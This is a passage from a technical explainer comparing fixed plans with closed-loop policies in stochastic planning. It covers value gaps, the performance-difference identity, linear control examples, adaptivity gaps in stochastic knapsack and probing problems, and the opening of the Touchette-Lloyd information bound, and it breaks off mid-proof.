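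The second test used 60 problems from the 2011 planning competition, ten from each of six domains, on which Wu and Khardon had compared SOGBOFA with backward methods. Each method replanned at every step, looking four or nine steps ahead to choose an action. The results are averages over 30 runs of 40 steps each, and the comparison used whichever horizon gave more reward on each problem.

| Domains | Level of randomness | Result for value belief propagation |
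|---|---|---|
| Crossing Traffic, Elevators, Skill Teaching, Traffic | Below 0.05 | Competitive with the best other methods |
| Game of Life | 0.18 on average | Clearly better than SOGBOFA |
| SysAdmin | 0.23 on average | Clearly better than SOGBOFA |

In Elevators, value belief propagation matched or beat SOGBOFA on most problems. The linear program did well in general, but not as well as value belief propagation.

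The small synthetic problems are better evidence about plans and policies than the competition problems. SOGBOFA both assumes a fixed plan and approximates its sums, so either could explain its lower scores in Game of Life and SysAdmin. Exact marginal MAP has no approximation error in the synthetic problems, so its losses there must come from scoring first actions as if the agent could not react later. Replanning doesn't necessarily correct this mistake, as Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show with a problem in which the agent can adjust how much it needs to react. The competition results are also weak evidence about speed, because SOGBOFA had ample time to finish its calculations and value belief propagation could use up to 150,000 rounds of messages per decision.

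### Inferring a distribution over policies

Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, returns to the idea of treating the whole policy as the unknown, but looks for a probability distribution over policies instead of the single best one. Each deterministic policy $\pi$ receives a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected total reward:

$$p(\pi) \propto e^{J(\pi)}$$

The most probable policy is the one with the highest expected reward, so the best policy is the same as in ordinary planning. To act, the agent samples from the distribution over policies, so the probability of each action is the total probability of the policies that select it.

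Averaging the reward over luck before taking the exponential avoids the preference for risk that comes with $\lambda = 1$. In a choice between a guaranteed reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2, both options have an expected reward of 1, so Tolpin's method gives each a probability of 0.5. Many earlier methods take the exponential of the reward in each run and then average, which would give the gamble a probability of 0.61.

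The scale of the rewards also matters in this method. If success is worth 1 in the A, B and C example, the most probable single policy starts with C and then reacts correctly. But most other policies that start with C react wrongly in at least one state, while every policy that starts with B succeeds three times in four. When the probabilities of all policies with the same first action are added up, the agent starts with B 37% of the time, A 32% and C 31%. If success is worth 10, it starts with C 72% of the time. Ordinary planning would choose C in both cases. Tolpin interprets the size of the rewards as the strength of the agent's preferences, so small differences in reward should leave more uncertainty about which policy the agent prefers.

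A distribution over policies also differs from a single randomised policy when the agent can return to the same state. In Tolpin's example, the agent can stop or continue. Stopping earns a reward of 1. Continuing earns nothing and returns the agent to the same state half the time; otherwise the run ends. The policy "always stop" has an expected reward of 1 and "always continue" has 0, so under a distribution over policies the agent stops with probability $e/(1+e) \approx 0.73$. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives a probability of only 0.55, because an agent that continues may return to the state and earn another bonus for randomness.

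There are too many policies to calculate the distribution directly. Tolpin's algorithm runs ten candidate policies at a time, choosing an action for each state when a candidate first reaches it and reusing that action on later visits. All the candidates must have the same luck, or the algorithm may favour a policy that was merely lucky. In a slippery grid world with a swamp next to the goal, the agent mostly took a safe detour when the candidates shared their luck, but often took the shortest path and risked slipping into the swamp when they didn't.

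In blackjack, the method lost 0.19 per game on average, compared with 0.06 for the best policy. Multiplying the rewards by 100 reduced the loss to 0.12, since larger rewards concentrate the distribution on better policies. But larger rewards didn't always help. On the easiest problem in Triangle Tireworld, where a car has to reach its goal despite possible flat tyres, dividing the rewards by five raised the success rate from 47% to 57%. The original rewards made the distribution so sharply peaked that the results varied widely between training runs.

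Tolpin's policies also assign the same action to a given state at every step. To represent the employee who should work for four days and quit on the fifth, the modeller would have to add the date to the state, which again multiplies the number of action variables.

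## Why the value gap can grow with the horizon

With five decisions, the delivery firm's best policy succeeds with probability 0.9963 and its best fixed plan with probability 0.9801, so the value gap is only 0.0162. In other problems the gap keeps growing with the horizon, sometimes exponentially. The gap is also commonly called the "value of information" (Russo, *Course Notes On Dynamic Optimization*, 2023).

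Each random outcome increases the number of states the agent could be in. A fixed plan takes the same action in all of them, and that action is usually wrong in some. Each wrong action lowers the expected reward a little, and these losses add up over the run.

### The performance-difference identity

Let $V^*_t(s)$ be the value that dynamic programming gives for state $s$ at step $t$. Suppose the agent takes some action $a$ in that state and follows the best policy from then on. Its expected reward is

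$$Q^*_t(s, a) = R(s, a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*_{t+1}(s')$$

$Q^*_t(s, a)$ equals $V^*_t(s)$ if $a$ is optimal and is lower otherwise. The difference $V^*_t(s) - Q^*_t(s, a)$ is the loss from choosing $a$ at time $t$ and acting optimally afterwards.

The total shortfall of a plan is the sum of these losses, averaged over the states the agent may be in at each step under the plan:

$$V^* - V(\text{plan}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\left[ V^*_t(s_t) - Q^*_t(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

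To derive this, take the expected value of $Q^*_t$ along a run of the plan. By the definition above,

$$\mathbb{E}[Q^*_t(s_t, a_t)] = \mathbb{E}[R(s_t, a_t)] + \mathbb{E}[V^*_{t+1}(s_{t+1})]$$

Substituting this into the sum gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left( \mathbb{E}[V^*_t(s_t)] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_{t+1}(s_{t+1})] \right) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}[R(s_t, a_t)]$$

The first sum telescopes to $\mathbb{E}[V^*_0(s_0)] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_T(s_T)]$. The first term is the value of the best policy. The second is the plan's expected final reward, and adding the expected rewards along the way gives the plan's value.

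The usual reference for this identity is *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), which proves a version for discounted infinite-horizon problems that compares any two policies. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (Blanchet, Hao and Xu, 2026) gives the finite-horizon version, which compares a policy with the best one. Both versions apply to fixed plans, because every plan corresponds to a policy that ignores the state.

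The delivery problem is small enough to check by hand. The plan is "load, load, drive, unload, unload", and the values come from the dynamic programming table for the same problem.

| Step | Action | When the action costs something | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load | Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Load | The box is already on the truck | 0.9 | 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.009 | 0.0081 |
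| 3 | Drive | The box is still on the ground | 0.01 | 0.81 − 0 = 0.81 | 0.0081 |
| 4 and 5 | Unload | Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected losses add up to the value gap of 0.0162. Half of it comes from a common mistake with a small loss and half from a rare mistake with a large one.

A plan can also take its whole loss at the start, before anything random happens. In the two-move example, going down earns 20 instead of 30, so the plan loses 10 on its first move and nothing afterwards. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) has a similar example, in which an obstacle blocks either the left or right passage of a short route. An agent with a fixed plan may therefore do best to take a costly safe route instead.

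### Matching the state at every step

Suppose one of $k$ states comes up at each step, all equally likely and regardless of what happened before. The agent has $k$ actions, one for each state, and earns 1 whenever its action matches the state. An agent that sees the state always matches it and earns $T$. A fixed plan matches with probability $1/k$ at each step, whichever actions it contains, so it earns $T/k$ on average. The value gap is

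$$T - \frac{T}{k} = T\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

With four states and ten steps, the policy earns 10 and the plan earns 2.5. Doubling the horizon doubles both values, so the gap grows from 7.5 to 15 while the ratio stays at 4.

The identity gives the same result. A mismatch incurs a loss of 1 and doesn't affect later steps, so the expected loss is $1 - 1/k$ at every step. The agent's uncertainty is no greater at the last step than at the first, so the gap can grow even if the spread of states doesn't.

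If the states are not equally likely, the best plan is to bet on the most likely one at every step, and the gap is $T(1 - p)$, where $p$ is that state's probability. With four equally likely states, adding an action that earns 0.5 in every state would also reduce the gap, from $0.75\,T$ to $0.5\,T$, because the best plan would use that action at every step.

The gap is the same if the state is drawn at random once, before the first step, and then stays fixed. The plan still earns $T/k$ on average, and the policy still earns $T$. However, the agent then needs to observe the state only once, rather than at every step as it must when the state keeps changing.

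### When every step has to match

Now keep the same states and actions, but pay the agent 1 at the end if it has matched every state and 0 otherwise. The policy still succeeds every time. The plan has to be right $T$ times in a row, so it succeeds with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^T = k^{-T}$$

With two states and ten steps, the open-loop plan has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. With twenty steps, the chance is less than one in a million. For $k$ states and $T$ steps, the closed-loop policy is $k^T$ times as likely to succeed as the open-loop plan, and this ratio grows exponentially with $T$. The difference between the two probabilities is $1 - k^{-T}$, which never reaches 1 and, with two states, rises only from 0.999 at ten steps to 0.999999 at twenty.

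The losses behave differently here because a plan that has already failed cannot lose any more value. At step $t$, counting from 0, the plan has a probability $k^{-t}$ of not having failed yet, and in that case its next action is wrong with probability $1 - 1/k$. With two states, the expected losses are $1/2, 1/4, 1/8, \ldots$, so most of the gap comes from the first few steps, however long the run is.

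This example also shows why the identity must use the states reached by following the plan. Under the best policy, the agent is on track at every step. If we averaged the plan's losses over the best policy's states, each step would contribute $1/2$ and ten steps would total 5, which is impossible because the maximum total reward is 1.

The logarithm of the ratio is $T \log_2 k$ bits. Under the best policy, the action reveals which of the $k$ states occurred, so the mutual information between state and action is $\log_2 k$ bits per step. The general bound on the loss from committing in advance is the total mutual information, $T \log_2 k$ bits, so the bound is exact for this problem.

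In practice a policy rarely succeeds every time. Suppose the delivery firm has to make many deliveries, each with five steps, and keeps its contract only if every box arrives.

| Deliveries | Fixed plan | Policy | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9801 | 0.9963 | 0.016 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.818 | 0.964 | 0.146 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.134 | 0.690 | 0.556 | 5.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000002 | 0.025 | 0.025 | about 13 million |

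The ratio grows by a factor of about 1.017 with each delivery. The difference grows at first but eventually shrinks, because after enough deliveries the policy will almost certainly have failed too. If the firm were paid for each box instead, the difference would be 0.0162 boxes per delivery, or about 16 boxes in 1,000 deliveries.

The number of possible policies grows exponentially with the horizon under both payment rules, so it does not predict how fast the value gap grows.

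### A system that has to stay on target

In the matching problems the agent's uncertainty about the state comes from one draw at a time. In many physical systems, the effects of old disturbances persist and new ones add to them. Let $x_t$ be a machine's distance from its target, positive on one side and negative on the other, and suppose that

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t + w_t$$

The agent chooses the correction $u_t$, which can be any number and adds nothing to the cost. The disturbance $w_t$ is random, with mean 0 and variance 1, and independent of everything before it. The number $a$ determines how much of the current error carries over to the next step. The machine starts on target, with $x_0 = 0$, and the cost of each step is the squared distance from the target at the end of that step. Since lower costs are better, the value gap is the plan's expected cost minus the policy's.

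An agent that sees $x_t$ can choose $u_t = -a\,x_t$. This cancels the old error and leaves only the new disturbance, so $x_{t+1} = w_t$. The expected cost is 1 per step, or $T$ in total. No policy does better, because the agent has to choose its correction before the disturbance happens.

Under a fixed plan, the corrections are numbers that the agent chose in advance. They shift the average position of the machine but have no effect on how widely its possible positions spread around that average. If $v_t$ is the variance of $x_t$, then

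$$v_{t+1} = a^2 v_t + 1$$

The expected cost of a step is the square of the average position plus the variance. The average is already 0, so the best plan makes no corrections, and its total cost is $v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_T$.

*Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) derives the same result for systems with several variables, where a matrix replaces $a$. The best fixed plan calculates each correction by multiplying the predicted average state by a factor, which is $-a$ in the one-variable example. A policy that treats its current estimate of the state as correct multiplies that estimate by the same factor, so it corrects errors that have occurred rather than those predicted at the start.

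Starting from $v_0 = 0$, the variance after $t$ steps is

$$v_t = 1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots + a^{2(t-1)}$$

Each term is what remains of one past disturbance. The value of $a$ determines whether old disturbances fade, persist or grow, and how fast the total cost grows.

| $a$ | Fixed plan, 10 steps | Policy, 10 steps | Fixed plan, 20 steps | Policy, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.9 | 10 | 26.2 | 20 |
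| 1 | 55 | 10 | 210 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 255 | 10 | 10,879 | 20 |

With $a = 0.5$, old disturbances fade quickly, and the variance levels off at $1/(1 - a^2) = 4/3$. The plan's cost then grows by about 1.33 per step, compared with 1 for the policy. The difference between the two costs keeps growing, but their ratio never exceeds $4/3$.

With $a = 1$, every disturbance stays at full size, so the variance after $t$ steps is $t$. The plan's total is $1 + 2 + \dots + T = T(T+1)/2$, which grows quadratically. The policy's total is $T$, so the difference is $T(T-1)/2$ and the ratio is $(T+1)/2$.

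With $a = 1.2$, the machine's dynamics magnify every disturbance, so the variance, the total cost, the difference and the ratio all grow exponentially.

The sign of $a$ doesn't matter, since only $a^2$ appears in the variance. If $a = 0$, the machine's next position doesn't depend on its current one, so a fixed plan is as good as any policy.

The performance-difference identity traces these costs to uncorrected errors. Failing to correct an error of $x_t$ adds $(a\,x_t)^2$ to the expected cost of the next step, and the best policy can then keep that error from adding any more. The expected loss at each step is therefore $a^2 v_t$, which levels off if $|a| < 1$, grows linearly if $|a| = 1$, and grows exponentially if $|a| > 1$.

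Control engineers call these systems stable, marginally unstable and unstable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that engineers generally avoid long periods of open-loop control because disturbances and small model errors can make the planned actions wrong. With $a = 1.2$, for example, an error of 0.1 in the assumed starting position grows to about 0.62 after ten steps, even without disturbances.

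The growth rate can be hard to identify from a short run. With $a = 0.99$, the plan's total cost after ten steps is about 51.8, almost as much as the 55 for $a = 1$. The total does eventually grow linearly, but only once the cost per step has levelled off near 50.

### Other costs and an inventory example

Corrections usually use resources such as fuel. In the standard form of the problem, which *Online Linear Quadratic Control* (2018) describes, the cost also includes the square of the correction. Over a long run, the best policy still sets the correction to a constant multiple of the state, and the constant always makes the system stable. If the correction and the error have equal weight and $a = 1.2$, the best correction is about $-0.79\,x_t$. This cancels only about two thirds of the error that would carry over. The average cost is about 1.95 per step, so the policy's total cost still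 grows linearly. If the system starts on target, the best fixed plan still makes no corrections, so its cost is the same as before and still grows exponentially.

Russo's notes describe a shop that places an order in each period before it knows the demand, and owes customers whatever it can't supply. Its stock in the next period is the current stock plus the order minus the demand. If the shop fixes its orders in advance, its errors in predicting demand therefore accumulate over the whole season, just as disturbances do with $a = 1$. If it checks its stock each period, it can order exactly as much as it sold in the last period, so only the latest error remains.

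The shop pays in proportion to the amount it holds or owes, rather than its square. The typical size of the accumulated error grows with $\sqrt{t}$, so the schedule's total holding and backlog cost grows roughly with $T^{1.5}$ instead of $T^2$. The cost of checking the stock and reordering grows only with $T$. The growth rate therefore depends on both the cost function and how errors accumulate.

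### Longer runs and more frequent decisions

An agent can make more decisions because the process lasts longer or because it acts more often. Blanchet and his co-authors point out that the two cases have different effects. If an agent holds each action for only a short time, a single wrong action does little damage, so doubling the number of decisions need not double the total loss.

We can see this in the system with $a = 1$. If the run lasts ten hours and the agent acts once an hour, the plan's cost is 55 and the policy's is 10, a gap of 45. If the agent instead acts every half hour, with half the variance in each disturbance and half the weight on each step's cost, the plan's cost is 52.5 and the policy's is 5, a gap of 47.5. The gap for a ten-hour run never exceeds 50, however often the agent acts. If the run lasts twenty hours, with one action an hour, the gap is 190.

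Acting every half hour, however, raises the ratio from 5.5 to 10.5, mainly because more frequent corrections halve the policy's cost.

### Differences, ratios and the limit on bounded rewards

The table gives the long-run growth of both measures. For costs, the ratio is the plan's cost divided by the policy's.

| Problem | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Each match earns 1 | Grows linearly | Stays at $k$ |
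| Every step must match | Approaches 1 | Grows exponentially |
| Linear system, $a = 0$ | Stays at 0 | Stays at 1 |
| Linear system, $0 < \lvert a \rvert < 1$ | Grows linearly | Approaches $1/(1 - a^2)$ |
| Linear system, $\lvert a \rvert = 1$ | Grows quadratically | Grows linearly |
| Linear system, $\lvert a \rvert > 1$ | Grows exponentially | Grows exponentially |

Ratios make the most sense for probabilities, where zero has a fixed meaning. For rewards, they depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. Adding 1 to the reward at every step of the first matching problem would leave the difference unchanged, but with four states it would reduce the ratio from 4 to 1.6.

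The difference cannot grow faster than linearly if rewards are bounded. Suppose the reward for each step is always between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and there is no separate final reward. Every total is then between $T r_{\min}$ and $T r_{\max}$, so

$$V^* - V(\text{plan}) \leq T\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$$

The gap in the first matching problem comes close to this limit when there are many states. With 100 states, the gap is $0.99\,T$ and the limit is $T$.

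If rewards are between 0 and 1, the value gap is at most $T$, because the agent can't lose the same reward twice. Bounding each term of the performance-difference identity separately gives a looser bound of $T(T+1)/2$, since a wrong action can lose up to $T$ in reward at the first step, $T - 1$ at the second, and so on. Suppose only the first action has to match the state, and a match gives a reward of 1 at every step while a mismatch gives none. The first action then has an expected loss of $T(1 - 1/k)$, and all the later losses are zero. The gap is the same as when the agent has to match a new state at each step.

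The linear system can exceed the limit because the squared distance has no maximum. If a physical stop limited the cost of each step to 4, the gap over ten steps could not exceed 40, even with $a = 1.2$. The gap would grow exponentially only until the machine was likely to hit the stop.

With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, rewards between 0 and 1 add up to at most $1/(1 - \gamma)$ over any horizon, so the value gap can't exceed this limit either. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 10, and the discounted gap in the first matching problem with four states levels off at 7.5. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit when comparing agents with different information about the future, and bounds the loss from committing to a few actions at a time.

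## Problems in which a fixed plan stays close to the best policy

The value gap can shrink as the horizon grows. In the London-to-Paris delivery, it rises when the firm first has time for a retry, then shrinks towards zero as the horizon lengthens further.

### Retrying without looking

Each attempt to load or unload in Khardon and Sanner's BoxWorld fails with probability 0.1. A fixed plan with $a$ attempts to load and $b$ to unload, where $a + b = T - 1$, therefore succeeds with probability

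$$(1 - 0.1^a)(1 - 0.1^b)$$

The best plan makes $a$ and $b$ equal, or as close to equal as it can. A driver who can see the box fails only if fewer than two of the $T - 1$ attempts work, so the best policy succeeds with probability

$$1 - 0.1^{T-1} - (T-1) \times 0.9 \times 0.1^{T-2}$$

| Steps | Best fixed plan | Best policy | Value gap | Plan's chance of failure divided by policy's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
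| 3 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.891 | 0.972 | 0.081 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.9801 | 0.9963 | 0.0162 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 0.98901 | 0.99954 | 0.0105 | 24 |
| 7 | 0.998001 | 0.999945 | 0.0019 | 36 |
| 9 | 0.9998000 | 0.9999993 | 0.0002 | 274 |

With three steps there is no time for a retry, so seeing the box makes no difference. With four steps there is one spare attempt, which in a fixed plan must be assigned in advance to loading or unloading, before it's known which will need it. After that, every two extra steps allow one more attempt at each job, which divides the plan's chance of failure by about ten. The gap in value between the plan and the best policy can't be larger than that chance, so it falls too.

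The last column keeps growing because the policy's chance of failure falls faster than the plan's. This matters if the firm has to make 1,000 deliveries without a failure. The fixed plan has almost no chance of this with five steps per delivery, but with nine it succeeds with probability 0.82, and the policy with probability 0.999. With eleven steps, the plan reaches 0.98. To be equally reliable over ten times as many deliveries, the plan needs about two more steps per delivery.

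The fixed plan can approach the policy's success probability because repeating an action does no harm. Suppose instead that loading again has a 90% chance of knocking a loaded box off the truck, and unloading again has a 90% chance of putting a delivered box back on. The best fixed plan is then to load once, drive, unload once and wait, which succeeds with probability 0.81 however much time there is. A driver who can see the box doesn't repeat an action that has worked, so the policy does as well as before. The difference between the two success probabilities is 0.162 with four steps and 0.186 with five, and it approaches 0.19 as the number of steps grows.

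To stay close to the best policy, a fixed plan also needs spare time, and using that time must not reduce the reward. BoxWorld's original reward is 10 for every step at which the box is in Paris, so delays reduce the total. A fixed plan can repeat "load, drive, unload, drive" for the whole run, since these actions never move a box that has already arrived. It delivers the box after 3.89 steps on average, compared with 3.22 for the policy. This delay of two thirds of a step lowers the expected reward by at most 6.7 at any horizon.

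### The adaptivity gap and the stochastic knapsack

Research on stochastic optimisation usually compares plans and policies by a ratio. Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008), in *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, call fixed plans nonadaptive and closed-loop policies adaptive. They define the adaptivity gap as the worst-case ratio between the best value of each kind, over all instances $I$ of a problem:

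$$\sup_I \frac{\text{ADAPT}(I)}{\text{NONADAPT}(I)}$$

For the deliveries in the table, the ratio of the best policy's value to the best plan's value is largest at four steps, where it is $0.972 / 0.891 \approx 1.09$. If the adaptivity gap is constant, the best plan earns at least a fixed share of the best policy's value at any horizon, but the difference between the two values can still grow with the horizon. When the agent earned 1 for each match with one of $k$ states, the ratio stayed at $k$ while the difference grew linearly.

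In the stochastic knapsack problem, the agent puts items one at a time into a knapsack with capacity 1. The agent knows each item's value in advance but learns the item's size only by inserting it. The run ends when an item doesn't fit, and that item earns nothing. The same model describes jobs of uncertain length on a machine with a deadline.

Dean and colleagues give an example with three items, each worth 1. Item 1 has size 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability, item 2 has size 0.8, and item 3 has size 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability. The best fixed order is 1, 2, 3, which earns 1.5 on average. A policy that starts with item 1, then inserts item 2 if it fits and tries item 3 if it doesn't, earns 1.75 on average, or 7/6 as much.

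"Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem: The Benefit of Adaptivity" proves that the best policy's expected value is at most 4 times that of the best fixed order, however many items there are. The proof sets the knapsack's capacity to 1 and counts any size above 1 as 1. The items that fit then have a total size of at most 1, and the item that overflows adds at most 1 more. A policy can use the earlier sizes to choose its next item, but it can't know that item's size in advance. The expected total of the average sizes of the items it tries therefore equals the expected total of their actual sizes, which is at most 2.

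The policy can't earn more than an agent who fills a knapsack of capacity 2 with items of these average sizes and may cut items into pieces. Each item's value in this packing is multiplied by its chance of fitting into an empty knapsack. Doubling the capacity at most doubles the packing's value, because the most valuable items per unit of size go in first. With a refined version of this bound, Dean and colleagues show that a simple fixed plan earns at least half the value of the packing for capacity 1. The plan inserts either one very valuable item or all the items in order of value per unit of average size. The two factors of 2 multiply to give the bound of 4.

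Nobody has found an instance in which the best fixed plan earns as little as a quarter of the best policy's value, which would hardly be close. Dean and colleagues had an example in which the ratio of the policy's value to the plan's was near 1.25. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Stochastic Knapsack*, raised this to 1.37, so the adaptivity gap is between 1.37 and 4. They also study a version in which an overflow forfeits everything in the knapsack, so a fixed plan has to decide in advance when to stop. For that version, they narrowed the range from 1.5–9.5 to 2–8.47. Checking the knapsack once can improve on the best fixed plan by a factor of up to 1.69.

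In the knapsack problem, observing item sizes does not help if they follow exponential distributions. The best policy then inserts items in decreasing order of value divided by average size, a result Dean and colleagues credit to Derman and co-workers. The agent can write this order down in advance because the remaining space never changes which item should come next.

### Diminishing returns

A value function is submodular if adding an item to a collection never helps more when the collection is larger. For example, a second sensor in the same room usually adds less than the first. In *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009) study such functions when items have independent random outcomes and extra items never reduce the value. They prove that the adaptivity gap is exactly $e/(e-1) \approx 1.58$ for a family of constraints that includes a limit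 on the number of items.

Their worst case resembles the delivery problem with very little spare time. There are $m$ targets, each attempt to hit one succeeds with probability $1/m$, and the agent has $m^2$ attempts in total. The best fixed plan makes $m$ attempts at each target. For large $m$, it hits each one with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^m \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63$$

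A policy moves on as soon as it hits a target. It needs $m$ attempts per target on average, so it hits nearly all of them. The fixed plan would hit about 86% of the targets with twice as many attempts, and 95% with three times as many.

Bradac, Singla and Zuzic (2019), in *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing*, also allow restrictions on the order of the choices, such as a route the agent has to follow. They prove that the adaptivity gap is then exactly 2, improving on the upper bound of 3 from *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing* (2016). To find a good fixed plan, they simulate the best policy with imaginary outcomes and list the items it picks. The agent then follows this list regardless of the real outcomes.

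To see why such a list earns at least half as much as the policy on average, let $I$ be the imaginary outcome of the first item and $R$ its real outcome. Both have the same distribution, so their expected values are equal. Now let the policy keep both outcomes, which can only help it. Because returns diminish, the pair is worth at most $f(I) + f(R)$, where $f$ is the value function, and this averages $2\,\mathbb{E}[f(R)]$. For the plan, count only $f(R)$ and pretend that it already has $I$ as well, which can only reduce what later items add. This gives

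$$\text{policy} \leq \mathbb{E}\left[2f(R) + \text{policy's later gains beyond } I \text{ and } R\right]$$

$$\text{plan} \geq \mathbb{E}\left[f(R) + \text{plan's later gains beyond } I \text{ and } R\right]$$

The same comparison works for every later item, so the plan earns at least half as much in total. Since this total is an average over random lists, at least one fixed list earns at least that much.

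In the example that reaches a ratio of 2, an agent tries to win a series of prizes, the first of which is worth 1. Each try succeeds with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and the agent can win each prize only once. Each try also multiplies the value of every later prize in the series by $1 - \varepsilon$. A policy that moves on after each win earns $2 - \varepsilon$ on average, while the best fixed plan earns 1 because it often keeps trying for a prize it has already won.

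### When the ratio has no constant bound

These results depend on independent outcomes. An agent following a policy may observe that it has already hit a target, but its observations never reveal which of the remaining items will turn out well. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh give an example without independence in which the gap is large. One of $n$ items is worth a large amount $M$ and the others are worth nothing. A further item reveals which one is valuable, and the agent may pick two items in total. A policy can pick the informative item first and then the valuable one, for a value of at least $M$. A fixed plan gets at most about $2M/n$, so the ratio is about $n/2$. In the matching problems, the state likewise determines which action is rewarded, so the gaps are large.

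In influence maximisation, an agent picks $k$ people in a social network to start spreading a product, and each link between people works with a known probability. Two starting people may reach others through the same links, so their results are not independent. It is still unknown whether the adaptivity gap is bounded by a constant. *Adaptivity Gaps for Influence Maximization* (De Azevedo and Hennebelle, 2026) raises the lower bound on the gap from 1.58 to about 2.62. It also proves an upper bound of $5\sqrt{k}$ for networks in which influence passes equally well in both directions along each link, and an upper bound of 2 for networks without loops.

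Returns may also fail to diminish because some items are useful only together. In *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First*, Rubinstein and Singla (2026) consider an agent that tests items and then keeps some of them, with general restrictions on which items it may test and which it may keep together. With $n$ items, the ratio can grow roughly as $(\log n)^2$. In their example, a policy tests the most valuable items first and uses the results to decide which group of less valuable items to test next.

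Travel between jobs also rules out a constant bound on the worst-case ratio, though the ratio grows extremely slowly. In stochastic orienteering, an agent has a time budget $B$ for travelling and doing jobs of uncertain length. Bansal and Nagarajan (2013), in *On the Adaptivity Gap of Stochastic Orienteering*, prove that the ratio grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log \log B}$. An earlier upper bound grows as $\log \log B$.

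If attempts cost money, repeating them without checking whether one has worked is no longer harmless. In another example from Asadpour and Nazerzadeh, an agent wants a single success worth 1, and each attempt works with probability 0.1 and costs 0.0948. The best fixed plan makes one attempt, for an expected profit of about 0.005. A second attempt would reduce the profit, because the agent would pay for it even if the first had worked. A policy of trying until the first success earns about 0.052, ten times as much. With success probability $p$ and a suitable cost, the ratio approaches $1/p$.

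Costs have a similar effect in the knapsack problem. *Stochastic Knapsack with Costs* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) finds that the adaptivity gap is proportional to the largest ratio of cost to profit among the jobs. The gap is large when profit margins are thin because running such a job too close to the deadline can lose far more than it would have earned. Fixing the order of the jobs in advance restores a constant bound if the agent can skip a job when too little time is left, but not if it can only stop early.

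A fixed plan can also cost much more than the best policy when the agent has to reach a target at the lowest cost. In stochastic set cover, the agent buys sets with random contents until they cover all $d$ objects. According to *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover* (2021), the adaptivity gap is at least of order $d$ and at most of order $d^2$.

Asadpour and Nazerzadeh note that letting the agent choose the same set repeatedly greatly reduces the gap between fixed plans and policies in stochastic set cover, a result they credit to Goemans and Vondrák. Suppose one set covers all but one of 100 objects, with the missing object chosen at random, and each of 100 other sets covers a different object. A policy buys the large set, sees which object is missing and buys the small set that covers it, for a total of two sets. An agent that follows a fixed list until everything is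 covered needs about 51.5 sets on average. If the agent can buy independent copies of the large set, a list of copies needs only about 2.01 on average, because two copies rarely miss the same object.

A few rounds of observation also help. *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (2018) proves that an agent with $r$ rounds can reach a target value $Q$ at about $Q^{1/r}$ times the cost of the best policy, ignoring logarithmic factors.

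The gap can be small even when the agent has to reach its target with certainty. *On Extensions of the Unanimous Vote Problem* (2026) includes a problem in which an agent flips coins with known biases until it has seen both heads and tails, and may flip any coin repeatedly. For any set of coins, the best fixed sequence takes at most 1.2 times as many flips on average as the best policy, and at most half a flip more. Both limits are reached when one coin always lands tails and another is fair. The best policy then flips the fair coin first, switches to the other coin after heads, and keeps flipping the fair one after tails. This policy takes 2.5 flips on average, and the best fixed sequence takes 3.

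## How much an observation can buy: the Touchette-Lloyd bound

Seeing earlier coin flips saves at most half a flip on average, while seeing the state in a matching problem can multiply the reward by any factor. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd (2000) measured observations and their benefits in bits and found a limit that covers both kinds of problem. Each bit of information lets a controller remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could without observing.

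### Entropy and mutual information

The bound uses two quantities from the variational account of planning. The entropy of a random variable $X$ is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, for example, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin.

The mutual information between $X$ and another variable $A$ is

$$I(X;A) = H(X) - H(X \mid A)$$

where $H(X \mid A)$ is the average entropy of $X$ once we know $A$.

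In Touchette and Lloyd's model, a system starts in a random state $X$, a controller takes one action $A$, and the system moves to a new state $X'$. The policy is blind if $A$ is independent of $X$, so that $I(X;A) = 0$, and sighted otherwise. A blind policy is therefore a one-step fixed plan, which may be randomised.

### The theorem and its proof

Let $\Delta H = H(X) - H(X')$ be the entropy that the controller removes. The theorem is

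$$\Delta H \leq \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max} + I(X;A)$$

The blind term $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$ is the most entropy that any blind policy can remove from any starting distribution. The theorem needs this term because some actions reduce uncertainty without any observation. For example, a robot that drives towards a wall for long enough ends up at the wall wherever it started.

Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, prove the theorem by splitting a sighted policy into several blind ones:

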